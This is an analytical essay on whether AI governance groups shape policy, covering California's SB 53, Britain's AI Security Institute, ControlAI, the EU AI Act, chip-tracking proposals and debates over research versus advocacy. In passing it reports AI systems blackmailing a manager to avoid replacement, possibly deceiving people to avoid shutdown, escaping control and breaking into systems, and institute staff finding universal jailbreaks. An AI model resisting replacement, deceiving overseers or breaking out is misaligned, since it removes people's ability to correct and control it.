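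SpaceXAI's release of Grok 4.5 in July without a transparency report looks like a much clearer case. The Midas Project pointed out the missing report the next day. Transformer commented that if this release didn't lead to enforcement, it was hard to imagine what would.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again. In May, OpenAI had published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that the group could find no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document only explains how its practices fit the rules. But the older framework has no separate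 category for loss of control, which the summer's escapes had made the most pressing of the four.

There is no public sign that California has taken any company to court under SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, may be investigating privately, and he has been building a team to oversee AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He can act quickly, as he did early this year when his office ordered xAI to stop its chatbot producing sexual images of people without their consent, while regulators around the world were investigating the same problem. A missing safety report may always be a lower priority because it has no obvious victim.

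Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so a watchdog can complain but cannot sue. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that individuals can sue only over the whistleblower protections. Some groups are therefore trying other laws. In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported. They sued under California's unfair competition law.

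SpaceXAI has brought a lawsuit that could undo transparency laws in all three states. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that the company would probably lose, but that if the states lost, Congress could not take this approach either. A federal preemption law could also override the state rules.

From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the summary lists no incidents for 2026, a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems, that would suggest the definition is too narrow. Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly support the law, already want California to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. One of them,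 Michael Chen, has since joined the office that receives the reports, which is the kind of benefit Dafoe expected from training researchers.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 Britain's government created what is now probably the world's most capable public body for testing advanced AI. It announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models that April, and in October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit a week later. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

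The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, is among the groups that claim to have helped move British policy in this direction. It had worked on these risks for several years before ChatGPT appeared, and former government advisers have vouched for its influence. But their general endorsement is weaker evidence than an official saying that the institute would not exist without the centre's advice. Zvi, who reviewed the centre in his guide to non-profits, found it hard to attribute Britain's new focus on frontier models to any particular source.

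Britain would probably have created some kind of testing body without any think tank's advice, because there were plenty of other influences on the government. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction that month. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in a new technology after leaving the European Union. Ian Hogarth, the investor he chose to run the taskforce, had already written a widely read newspaper essay against the race to build "God-like AI".

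It is easier to show that non-profits helped the institute do its work. The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and the group now called METR, which had experience of testing models for dangerous abilities. Few people had such experience in 2023. Without these partners, the taskforce would have started more slowly or relied more on the companies it was meant to examine.

In December 2025 the institute reported that its staff had found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get a model to answer harmful requests, in every system they had tested. It also reported progress between two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. This July its staff took only hours to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that gave users access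 to potentially dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

So testing by a government body has led a company to improve its safeguards, which is one of the later steps in the theory of change from the second section. But OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. The institute can't demand access to a model, so it tests mostly what companies choose to show it, and it can't block a model's release or fine its developer. Fixing a jailbreak makes misuse harder, but it doesn't make a model less likely to escape human control.

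Britain still has no law on frontier AI. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but has repeatedly postponed the bill. By contrast, some American states have binding laws, though the federal body that tests models is weak.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is trying to change this by briefing British legislators one at a time. It says it briefed more than 70 between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025 more than 100 legislators, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had publicly backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

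ControlAI's campaign looks much more successful than the lobbying in the American experiments, where lobbyists asked legislators for a tweet and got nothing. But unlike those experiments, the campaign has no control group. Legislators who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably already more worried than their colleagues, and news about AI may have persuaded some of them anyway. Even so, it is hard to believe that so many would have endorsed the same statement without being asked.

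The endorsements may not matter much. Even if all 100 signatories sat at Westminster, they would make up about 7% of the two houses. The government controls most of Parliament's timetable, and signing a statement commits a legislator to very little. ControlAI has so far shown that it can get politicians to say publicly that they are worried, which might make a bill easier to pass later.

ControlAI has since taken the same approach in Canada, where its staff have briefed legislators and testified before a House of Commons committee studying AI. Any effect on Canadian law will also take time, because the previous government's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. Public statements are a reasonable early measure of the group's progress in both countries, but donors should eventually want to see votes or amendments.

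### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. A system that screened job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a chatbot would mostly have to disclose that it was a machine. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to thousands of uses and which worry safety groups the most.

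That summer the Future of Life Institute asked for the Act to cover them. The Future Society, a smaller non-profit with staff in Brussels, pressed for similar changes, and both groups claim some credit for the resulting rules. The Future of Life Institute was willing to start public arguments, as it did with its letter calling for a pause, while The Future Society worked more quietly with policymakers.

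The dates give the groups' claim some support. National governments began discussing general-purpose systems in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT made such systems famous, when few others were asking them to. But the text they discussed that month would have exempted these systems from most of the Act, so whoever drafted it had noticed the issue without accepting the groups' answer. The European Parliament added much stronger rules in 2023, but by then ChatGPT had 100 million users, and it would have been strange for a new AI law to ignore it.

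The rules nearly disappeared in November 2023. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose models after lobbying by two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Safety groups and well-known researchers replied with open letters, articles and private meetings, and the rules survived in the final deal that December. As with the American moratorium, many others wanted the same outcome, above all the Parliament's negotiators, who refused to drop the rules. Industry also had far more access to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

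The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Unlike California, the EU can also apply these rules to models below the threshold, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous ones. This partly addresses Newsom's objection that small models might be dangerous too.

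### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties only in general terms. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants commented. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led one of the groups that wrote the chapter on safety and security. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, whose paper had suggested the 10²⁶ threshold two years before, was vice-chair of another.

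This is some of the best evidence that an AI governance organisation has shaped a rule, because one of its staff openly helped to write it. The AI Office could have appointed someone else, but it had few candidates who knew the subject well and didn't work for an AI company, and non-profits had trained many of them.

The code has probably affected at least one company's documents, since it requires developers to consider the same four categories of risk that OpenAI used in its framework this May. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI has not yet applied them to its main models, the code has changed OpenAI's promises more than its practices.

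Signing the code is voluntary. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with powers that no American state has anything comparable to. It can demand documents, test models itself, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current revenue, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

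After four months it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers, but it tends to move slowly. The largest platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, from August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine under the act, against X, in December 2025. If it took as long with AI models, the first fine would come near the end of 2028.

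### Is the AI Act bad law?

Many people in business think the Act does more harm than good. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on its main requirements. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's main report on its weak economic growth, also called for part of it to be delayed. They complain that the Act is long, unclear and overlaps with other European laws, so that large American companies can afford the lawyers to deal with it while European start-ups cannot. Meta refused to sign the code partly because it thought the code went well beyond the Act.

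Defenders of the rules on general-purpose models can accept much of this. Most of the compliance burden comes from the rules on uses such as hiring and credit, which the Commission had proposed before the safety groups got involved. The duties for systemic risk apply only to the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, and most of those companies had already promised similar measures. A donor who supported the Future of Life Institute's work in Brussels is therefore responsible for at most a small part of the Act's costs.

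People worried about extinction object instead that the Act may not reach the most dangerous systems. It applies to models that companies put on the European market, and almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. A company could use a powerful model to automate its own research in San Francisco for months before offering it in Europe. California's requirement to report on internal models deals with this more directly, although it only produces confidential summaries.

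The reply is that few companies will give up the European market, and that following one set of safety procedures is cheaper than following two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement between American states and other governments on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. Such agreement makes it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving, which was one of Muehlhauser's worries about regulation. But the laws could all share a weakness, since each relies heavily on plans that the companies write themselves.

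In the table below, the strength of the evidence refers only to whether the groups affected the measure, not to whether the measure makes extinction less likely.

| Place | Measure | The groups' role | Strength of the evidence | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American states | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Encode and two partners sponsored SB 53 | Good for California, thin for New York and Illinois | Binding, with small fines and no known court case under SB 53 |
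| Britain | AI Security Institute | Think tanks advised officials, and safety non-profits helped with early testing | Weak for its creation, better for its early work | None, since companies cooperate voluntarily |
| European Union | AI Act rules on general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice | Two groups lobbied for the rules from 2021, and a GovAI researcher helped to lead the drafting of the code | Moderate for the Act, good for the code | The Act is binding, with large fines; signing the code is voluntary |

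## Is much of the research empty or unread?

Most people in AI governance are researchers, but few papers appear in the history of the laws above. Critics often conclude that the rest of the research is empty, which can mean four things. A paper may recommend nothing more specific than "greater international coordination". It may make a sound, specific proposal that nobody in power reads. It may leave out its authors' fear of human extinction. Or it may be clear and widely read but about something that has no bearing on extinction.

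A donor should respond differently to each criticism. Better editing might fix a vague paper, and someone who knows the relevant officials might get an unread paper noticed, but neither would help a paper on the wrong subject.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the research is empty or unread, so critics and defenders both have to argue from examples. Someone could draw a random sample of papers from the institutes' websites and ask former officials to rate them.

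### Vague, unread or beside the point

One test for vagueness is whether an official could tell if they had followed the advice. A government told to "coordinate more", for example, could comply by holding one extra meeting. Some advocates complain that most governance papers make general predictions or compare broad types of policy without commenting on any actual bill, an omission that was easier to excuse before such bills existed.

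But some of the research is specific. IAPS surveyed 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and picked out the most promising. A science funding agency could use the results to choose grants.

It is harder to find out whether anyone reads the papers. "Most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper," writes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026), but he gives no readership figures. Institutes tend to advertise their output rather than their readership. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology, which works on several technologies besides AI, highlights the 97 recommendations it issued in 2025. That number would be the same if nobody had adopted any of them.

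Research can also influence officials who never read it. Segerie's group used one paper in most of its presentations to policymakers. The paper describes experiments in which AI models behaved harmfully in simulated workplaces, sometimes by blackmailing a manager who planned to replace them. Download counts would miss this influence. But the paper is technical research, so this example doesn't show that officials hear about policy papers in the same way.

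The charge of irrelevance is the hardest to settle. GovAI's comparison of data centre costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates looks irrelevant to extinction. It matters only if the location of data centres affects who controls advanced AI or how carefully they build it, and some people in the field think it does. Since experts disagree so much about which policies reduce the risk, it's probably unreasonable to demand proof that a paper is relevant. A donor can still ask its authors to explain the connection, and be suspicious if they can't.

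A commenter on *Our current big stupid*, an essay about preparing for wider agreement on the danger, similarly complains that much of the field works on ideas within the current Overton window, the range of policies that politicians find acceptable to discuss. Such ideas are easier to get adopted. But if politicians suddenly become much more worried, as some did this year, few people may have worked out the stronger measures they then want.

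### Leaving out extinction

Segerie accuses his own field of self-censorship. He writes that members of some think tanks discuss extinction freely with him, but that almost all of these think tanks obscure their message in public. Readers can't check this because he doesn't name them. He also admits to having a stake in the question, since his organisation, CeSIA, does the kind of work he wants donors to fund.

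His account is more convincing when he describes his own conduct. When CeSIA redesigned its website, someone persuaded the staff to remove the page about risks. He now thinks this was a mistake, though it made the group look a bit more like an established institution. He also regrets removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the published Q&A for a campaign for "red lines", meaning international limits on what AI may do.

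His main example is a joint submission by about ten civil society groups to an international consultation. Most of them had signed the red lines campaign's public call. The final text referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but didn't name any, not even cyberattacks. The groups hoped the document would gain them access, and they worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and pushed for the text to name specific risks. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named them. He calls the other groups thoughtful and their choice defensible.

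This is good evidence that some groups deliberately leave out what worries them most. The letter was also vague for the same reason, so an official who wanted to ban unacceptable risks would not have learned from it what to ban.

To show that the problem is widespread, Segerie's group searched for exact strings of letters in the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of meetings that began in Geneva this summer. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions (34%), while 32 (2%) discussed biological risks. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 15 each (1%), and "takeover" appeared in one.

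Exact matching exaggerates the contrast. "Cyber" is part of many common words, such as "cybersecurity", whereas "takeover" is jargon that someone worried about the same outcome might never use. Searching for "superintelligence" also misses "superintelligent", and searching for "artificial general intelligence" misses authors who write only "AGI".

A commenter called the result misleading and used an AI model, Claude, to check every submission for concern about loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. The check found 108, or 7%, including those from the African Union, which warned that AI might deceive people to avoid being shut down, and from a South Korean government institute. Segerie accepted that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow and added a correction. But he pointed out that losing control of an AI system does not necessarily mean extinction. He used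 another model to check the 64 submissions that his group's software had tagged as about AI pursuing its own goals. Only about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

After correction, about 7% of submissions raised loss of control and under 1% mentioned extinction or something comparable. Both figures depend on a language model's reading of the submissions. The extinction figure could also be too low, because Segerie checked only 64 submissions, which leaves out at least 44 of the commenter's 108.

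Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of self-censorship, because most people who don't mention extinction probably don't expect it. Segerie presents the submissions as coming from civil society groups, but IT-Online reports that individuals sent them too, and the commenter's examples include public bodies. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", so she was not hiding a fear of extinction.

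The form also discouraged long lists of concerns. Respondents could give up to four priorities with brief explanations, and at least one answer had a 300-word limit. The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from IHRB, a human rights institute, mentions "loss of control in high-stakes contexts" once, alongside accidents and malicious use. Whether this counts as concern about loss of control depends on how the reader defines it.

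A better study would start with organisations whose leaders have publicly said that AI could cause extinction, then count how many left that risk out of their submissions. Segerie thinks the low numbers are a sign of self-censorship, but he doesn't separate these organisations from everyone else. For now, his story about the joint submission is stronger evidence than his count.

### A proposal to track chips

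Two real outputs show how the charges can come apart. They are hand-picked, so they can't show how common good or bad research is.

The first is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which proposes a way to catch people smuggling advanced AI chips to China in breach of American export controls. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shenzhen couldn't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away, that quickly. A smuggler could delay the reply, but this would only make the chip seem farther from where it should be. The method is much less precise than GPS, but anyone can fake a GPS signal for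 about $200.

An official could use this paper, which compares the available methods, recommends one, and suggests that companies try it first on the chips most likely to be smuggled. But by its own description it is an initial introduction, and it lists problems that still need solving, so nobody could have copied a finished rule from it.

Its estimate of the cost, under $1 million to set up and run for several years, also looks too low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing servers might cost less. Even $12.5 million is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that secretly reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer.

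Lawmakers took up the idea. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the government to explore location checks. IAPS claims that the bill incorporated its research and that the plan reflected its recommendations. The content matches, but the claim of influence is the institute's own. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, is a physicist who has designed computer chips. He told Reuters before the bill was introduced that the technology was readily available, so he may not have needed a think tank to suggest it.

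Smuggling scandals seem to have helped the bill advance in Congress more than research did. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a Super Micro Computer co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) links the momentum in November to the Democrats' election victory and a scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive.

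By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Nvidia has already begun to act, saying on 30 November that it would require some foreign data centres to use software that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

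However, the law might not require IAPS's method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, quotes the version that the House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including periodic inspections. Rehman points out that if inspections are predictable, companies could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive.

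It is less clear that tracking chips would make extinction less likely. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Erich Grunewald of IAPS thought smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity to train AI models. Stopping the trade could slow Chinese developers a lot, which might give American companies more time for safety work, if they chose to use it that way. Governments might also one day use location checks to enforce an agreement limiting the training of dangerous models.

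But the law would do nothing about a dangerous model that an American company trained legally at home. It would also show only where chips are, not let anyone switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### A question about autonomy

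The second output comes from the UN consultation, where the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, described the problem as an "ungoverned transfer of autonomy" from people to opaque AI systems whose behaviour is hard to reverse. It proposed organising the UN's seven themes around the single question of how autonomous each system is relative to its users and whether anything governs that level of autonomy.

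Before an official could act on that question, someone would have to define the levels of autonomy, find a way to measure them, and decide what safeguards each level needs. No government appears to have based a rule on it, though the UN talks have barely started and their organisers received more than 1,500 other submissions.

Yet CFG's question is closer than chip smuggling to loss of control, the danger that people in this field worry about most. Suppose a regulator turned it into a rule that no company may let an AI system work on its own training code for more than a day without human review. This invented rule might be bad, but it would address loss of control directly. Calling both CFG's and IAPS's work "empty", or neither, misses that CFG's diagnosis is relevant despite being vague, while IAPS's specific proposal may not affect the chance of extinction much.

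The comparison is slightly unfair to CFG, because a consultation form leaves much less room for detail than a technical paper. But even in 300 words, a group can propose one rule and name the body that should enforce it, which would be an easy improvement.

### Do open questions need more study?

Defenders of research reply that nobody can write good rules before answering some hard questions. Chip tracking supports their argument. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, a claim that researchers could check. In September, according to Infobae, CSET concluded that the cheapest available way to track chips was to time signals.

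In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel address a different weakness, which is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Segerie agrees that open questions need research. He objects to studying risks that people already understand well enough to act on, which he thinks can become a way of avoiding action. He cites ratings of companies' risk management by SaferAI, a non-profit. The best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found at any of them would score 59%. The best company could gain those 24 points by copying the others, without any new research. The remaining 41 points may depend partly on new discoveries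 and partly on known ideas that every company has avoided.

A donor can check fairly well whether this reply holds for a single project by asking the researchers which decision depends on the findings and who will make it. If they can't say, the study may still turn out to be useful, but they shouldn't defend it as preparation for a rule.

### Did vague early work train useful people?

Another reply is that writing the early papers trained people who later held important jobs, even if nobody used the papers. This is part of Dafoe's case for research as a way of building assets. There is some evidence that the field's training programmes place people well. GovAI reports that alumni of its programmes went to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind in 2025. Segerie says that about 150 of some 400 alumni of ML4Good, a series of short courses he founded, now work at places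 like the EU's AI Office and the UK institute.

Anyone can check where GovAI's alumni work, but it is much harder to learn whether they would have got those jobs anyway, or whether they do them differently because of what they once wrote. GovAI could find out a little by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. If they ended up in government as often as the alumni did, the programme probably added little to its alumni's careers.

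ML4Good also weakens the argument that vague papers are useful for training people, because it consists of short courses rather than years of research. A donor who mainly wants trained people may get them more cheaply by funding courses and placements. Researchers also presumably learn at least as much about government from writing a precise proposal as from writing a vague one.

### Does quiet wording win more?

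Finally, some groups leave out extinction because they think they will win more that way. The campaign for chip tracking gives that belief some support. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), IAPS told the White House that its advice would build trust in American AI and deny advantages to adversaries. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund argued that the Chip Security Act would make America more competitive. The centre had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so its views were public, but it chose a different argument for this bill.

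Lawmakers had similar motives. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft of the bill, opens by saying that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the Office of Senator Jim Banks' website, called the bill's progress a big win for "China hawks". An argument about extinction would probably have gained few extra votes from these lawmakers, and might have lost some.

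Still, nobody ran a blunt campaign for the same bill, so this campaign can't be compared with one. ControlAI got more than 100 British legislators to endorse its warnings, which suggests that blunt campaigns don't always fail. People who use quiet language aren't always hiding their motives, since many who work on chip controls care about national security for its own sake.

Groups could test part of this reply by sending a letter that mentions extinction to a randomly chosen half of legislators' offices, sending the other half the same request without the mention, and comparing how many meetings each letter produces. This would not show which letter leads to better laws.

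Groups can also compromise between silence and bluntness. Segerie accepts that holding back can make sense in a first meeting. He suggests that groups unwilling to name the risk themselves invite researchers who will. AI Safety Connect does this at its events alongside international AI summits.

His best argument against quiet wording is that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it won't be able to defend it once it becomes inconvenient. The chip law may eventually test this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that tracking makes sense only while the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. The Trump administration has already allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese customers. If a future government decides to sell China far more, the argument that won over Congress will no longer apply, and few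 lawmakers will have heard any other reason to track the chips.

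## Would the money do more for advocates than for researchers?

If officials don't read good proposals, donors could pay people to promote existing proposals instead of paying for new ones. Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed case for this in a series of essays in 2025. He was running the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that had almost run out of money, so he had a strong interest in the conclusion.

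Green-Lowe argues that people will probably lose control of advanced AI unless someone changes AI companies' incentives. He thinks only Congress can do this lastingly, because a new president can cancel old executive orders and Congress can override state laws. Research can't change incentives by itself. At best it helps the advocates who persuade Congress, and he thinks there are too few advocates to use much of it.

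### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people, mostly by job title, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers' time between the two groups according to what their staff did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers, and people who recruit or train others.

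He hasn't published the list, because some groups don't want to be known for working on extreme risks, so outsiders can't easily check it. But a few mistakes would make little difference. He excluded CAIP's ten staff and Epoch AI's 22. Counting all of CAIP's staff as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, and counting Epoch's as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Researchers also brief officials, but he estimates that the ratio would still be almost three to one even if they all spent a tenth of their time on this and did it half as well as professionals.

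A bigger problem is that unions, consumer groups and child-safety campaigners lobby for rules on AI too, not just safety groups. They helped to defeat the moratorium on state laws, and a list of 56 advocates can't include many of them. A researcher whose analysis reaches them helps far more than 56 people.

### Would one more researcher add anything?

Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is worth hiring when there are 1,000 builders, but if only two people work on the site, both should be building.

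Suppose that influence equals the number of advocates multiplied by the average quality of their proposals. With 56 advocates, adding one raises influence by about 1.8% (1 ÷ 56). To match that, an extra researcher would have to improve every advocate's proposals by 1.8%, which is a lot to expect when there are already 202 researchers. With 560 advocates, an improvement of 0.18% would be enough.

Researchers also help governments directly, which this formula leaves out. A GovAI researcher helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and non-profits with experience of testing models helped Britain's institute get started. The formula also assumes that new advocates would be as good as the existing ones, though CAIP had trouble finding suitable people even for a staff of ten.

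Green-Lowe's complaint applies to some kinds of research more than others. He ranks work by how many steps it is from changing companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators can change them directly, advocates are one step away, and people who draft bills are two. Commentary on somebody else's proposal is three steps away, and general theory is four. He counts a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause extinction as general theory, since it mostly recommends further research. He would have 10 or 20% of the field drafting bills.

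### Policies that nobody promoted

Green-Lowe argued that the field already had more ideas than it could use. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that nobody had worked out in enough detail to adopt, or that nobody was seriously promoting. In 2020, for example, GovAI suggested that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. The paper included possible profit brackets, but nobody had written a clause that a company could put in its charter. In 2021, LawAI suggested that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on safety standards, but according to Green-Lowe, nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

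Parts of at least two of these policies have since found supporters. Representative Latta's draft amendment this June would exempt some safety agreements from competition law, and congressional leaders have agreed to put chip tracking into the defence bill. These cases somewhat support Dafoe's view that research can go unused for years until someone needs it. But LawAI's idea took five years to reach a draft amendment, and Green-Lowe would reasonably say that an advocate could have got it there sooner.

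Many of the orphans on the list also need more research. One idea was to make AI developers carry insurance, but Green-Lowe admits that CAIP never worked out how much cover the law should require. Someone would have to study insurance markets to answer that. His complaint is that little research ends in a usable text, and a donor could fix some of that by paying researchers to draft such texts.

### Do funders favour people like themselves?

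Green-Lowe blames the shortage of advocates partly on grantmakers. Among grantmaking staff at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he found about four people with a research background for every one with experience of political advocacy. None of the staff seemed to have made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and supplies much of this field's money and staff.

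He also complains that these funders had no written scoring system for most AI governance grants. He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He sent a draft of his criticism to all five funders. Several corrected details, though he says none of the corrections affected his main point.

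He has evidence about the grantmakers' careers, which are public, but he is guessing that those careers bias their decisions. The tax rules on lobbying would push money towards research whatever the grantmakers' backgrounds.

A scoring system would also be less useful for advocacy than for homelessness services. If a funder gave points for meetings with Congress, groups would seek more meetings whether or not these influenced policy. Teles and Schmitt, political scientists who wrote about evaluating advocacy, would rather funders judge how well a group adapts and whether others respect it. But Green-Lowe fairly complains that he never learned what results his funders expected, which they could have told him without a scoring system.

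### What the Center for AI Policy did

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023, with money from private donors and the Lightspeed Grants programme. The center openly asked Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks. In April 2024 it published a model bill, which it rewrote a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The second version would have required private audits of the most advanced models and let a small government office block a model if the audit was inadequate. People who suffered at least $1 billion of damage in an AI disaster could have sued.

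Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events in under two years, with an average staff of about six. Many of the congressional staff he met knew very little. At least five offices were surprised in December 2024 to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, and the head of one district office asked for help explaining what a data centre was. Such ignorance was probably easier to correct in a conversation than with a paper.

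The meetings are evidence of effort. Green-Lowe's best claim of influence is that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for example to protect the financial independence of safety officials. He wouldn't name the offices, saying this would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed. CAIP was the only listed supporter of a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. This is weak evidence of CAIP's influence, but it supports Green-Lowe's claim that useful bills lacked advocates.

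In June 2025 the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff for lack of money. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

Green-Lowe treats CAIP's closure as a sign that funders undervalue advocacy. A former colleague who also wants more money for advocates said that CAIP had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that disagreements over its direction contributed to the early departure of two founding members. People who knew the funders told this colleague that CAIP's own problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. The colleague's account is fairly credible, since it weakens the colleague's own case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP, so at least one big funder was willing to pay for its kind of work.

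### How many policymakers are convinced?

Segerie takes the argument further in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He thinks policymakers pass through four levels of belief, and gives rough numbers for the US Congress.

| Level | What the policymaker thinks or does | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem | 40 at levels 0 and 1 together |
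| 1 | Believes that AI poses an existential risk | Included in the 40 |
| 2 | Actively pushes for measures against it | No estimate |
| 3 | Pushes for them even at some cost or when isolated | About 3 |

The 40 are the members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. Many others may know about the problem but have said nothing, and some of the 40 may have mentioned it without believing in it. A commenter proposed eight levels instead, which separate private concern, public statements and action. Segerie accepted the change, which would help donors because they can observe statements and votes but not beliefs.

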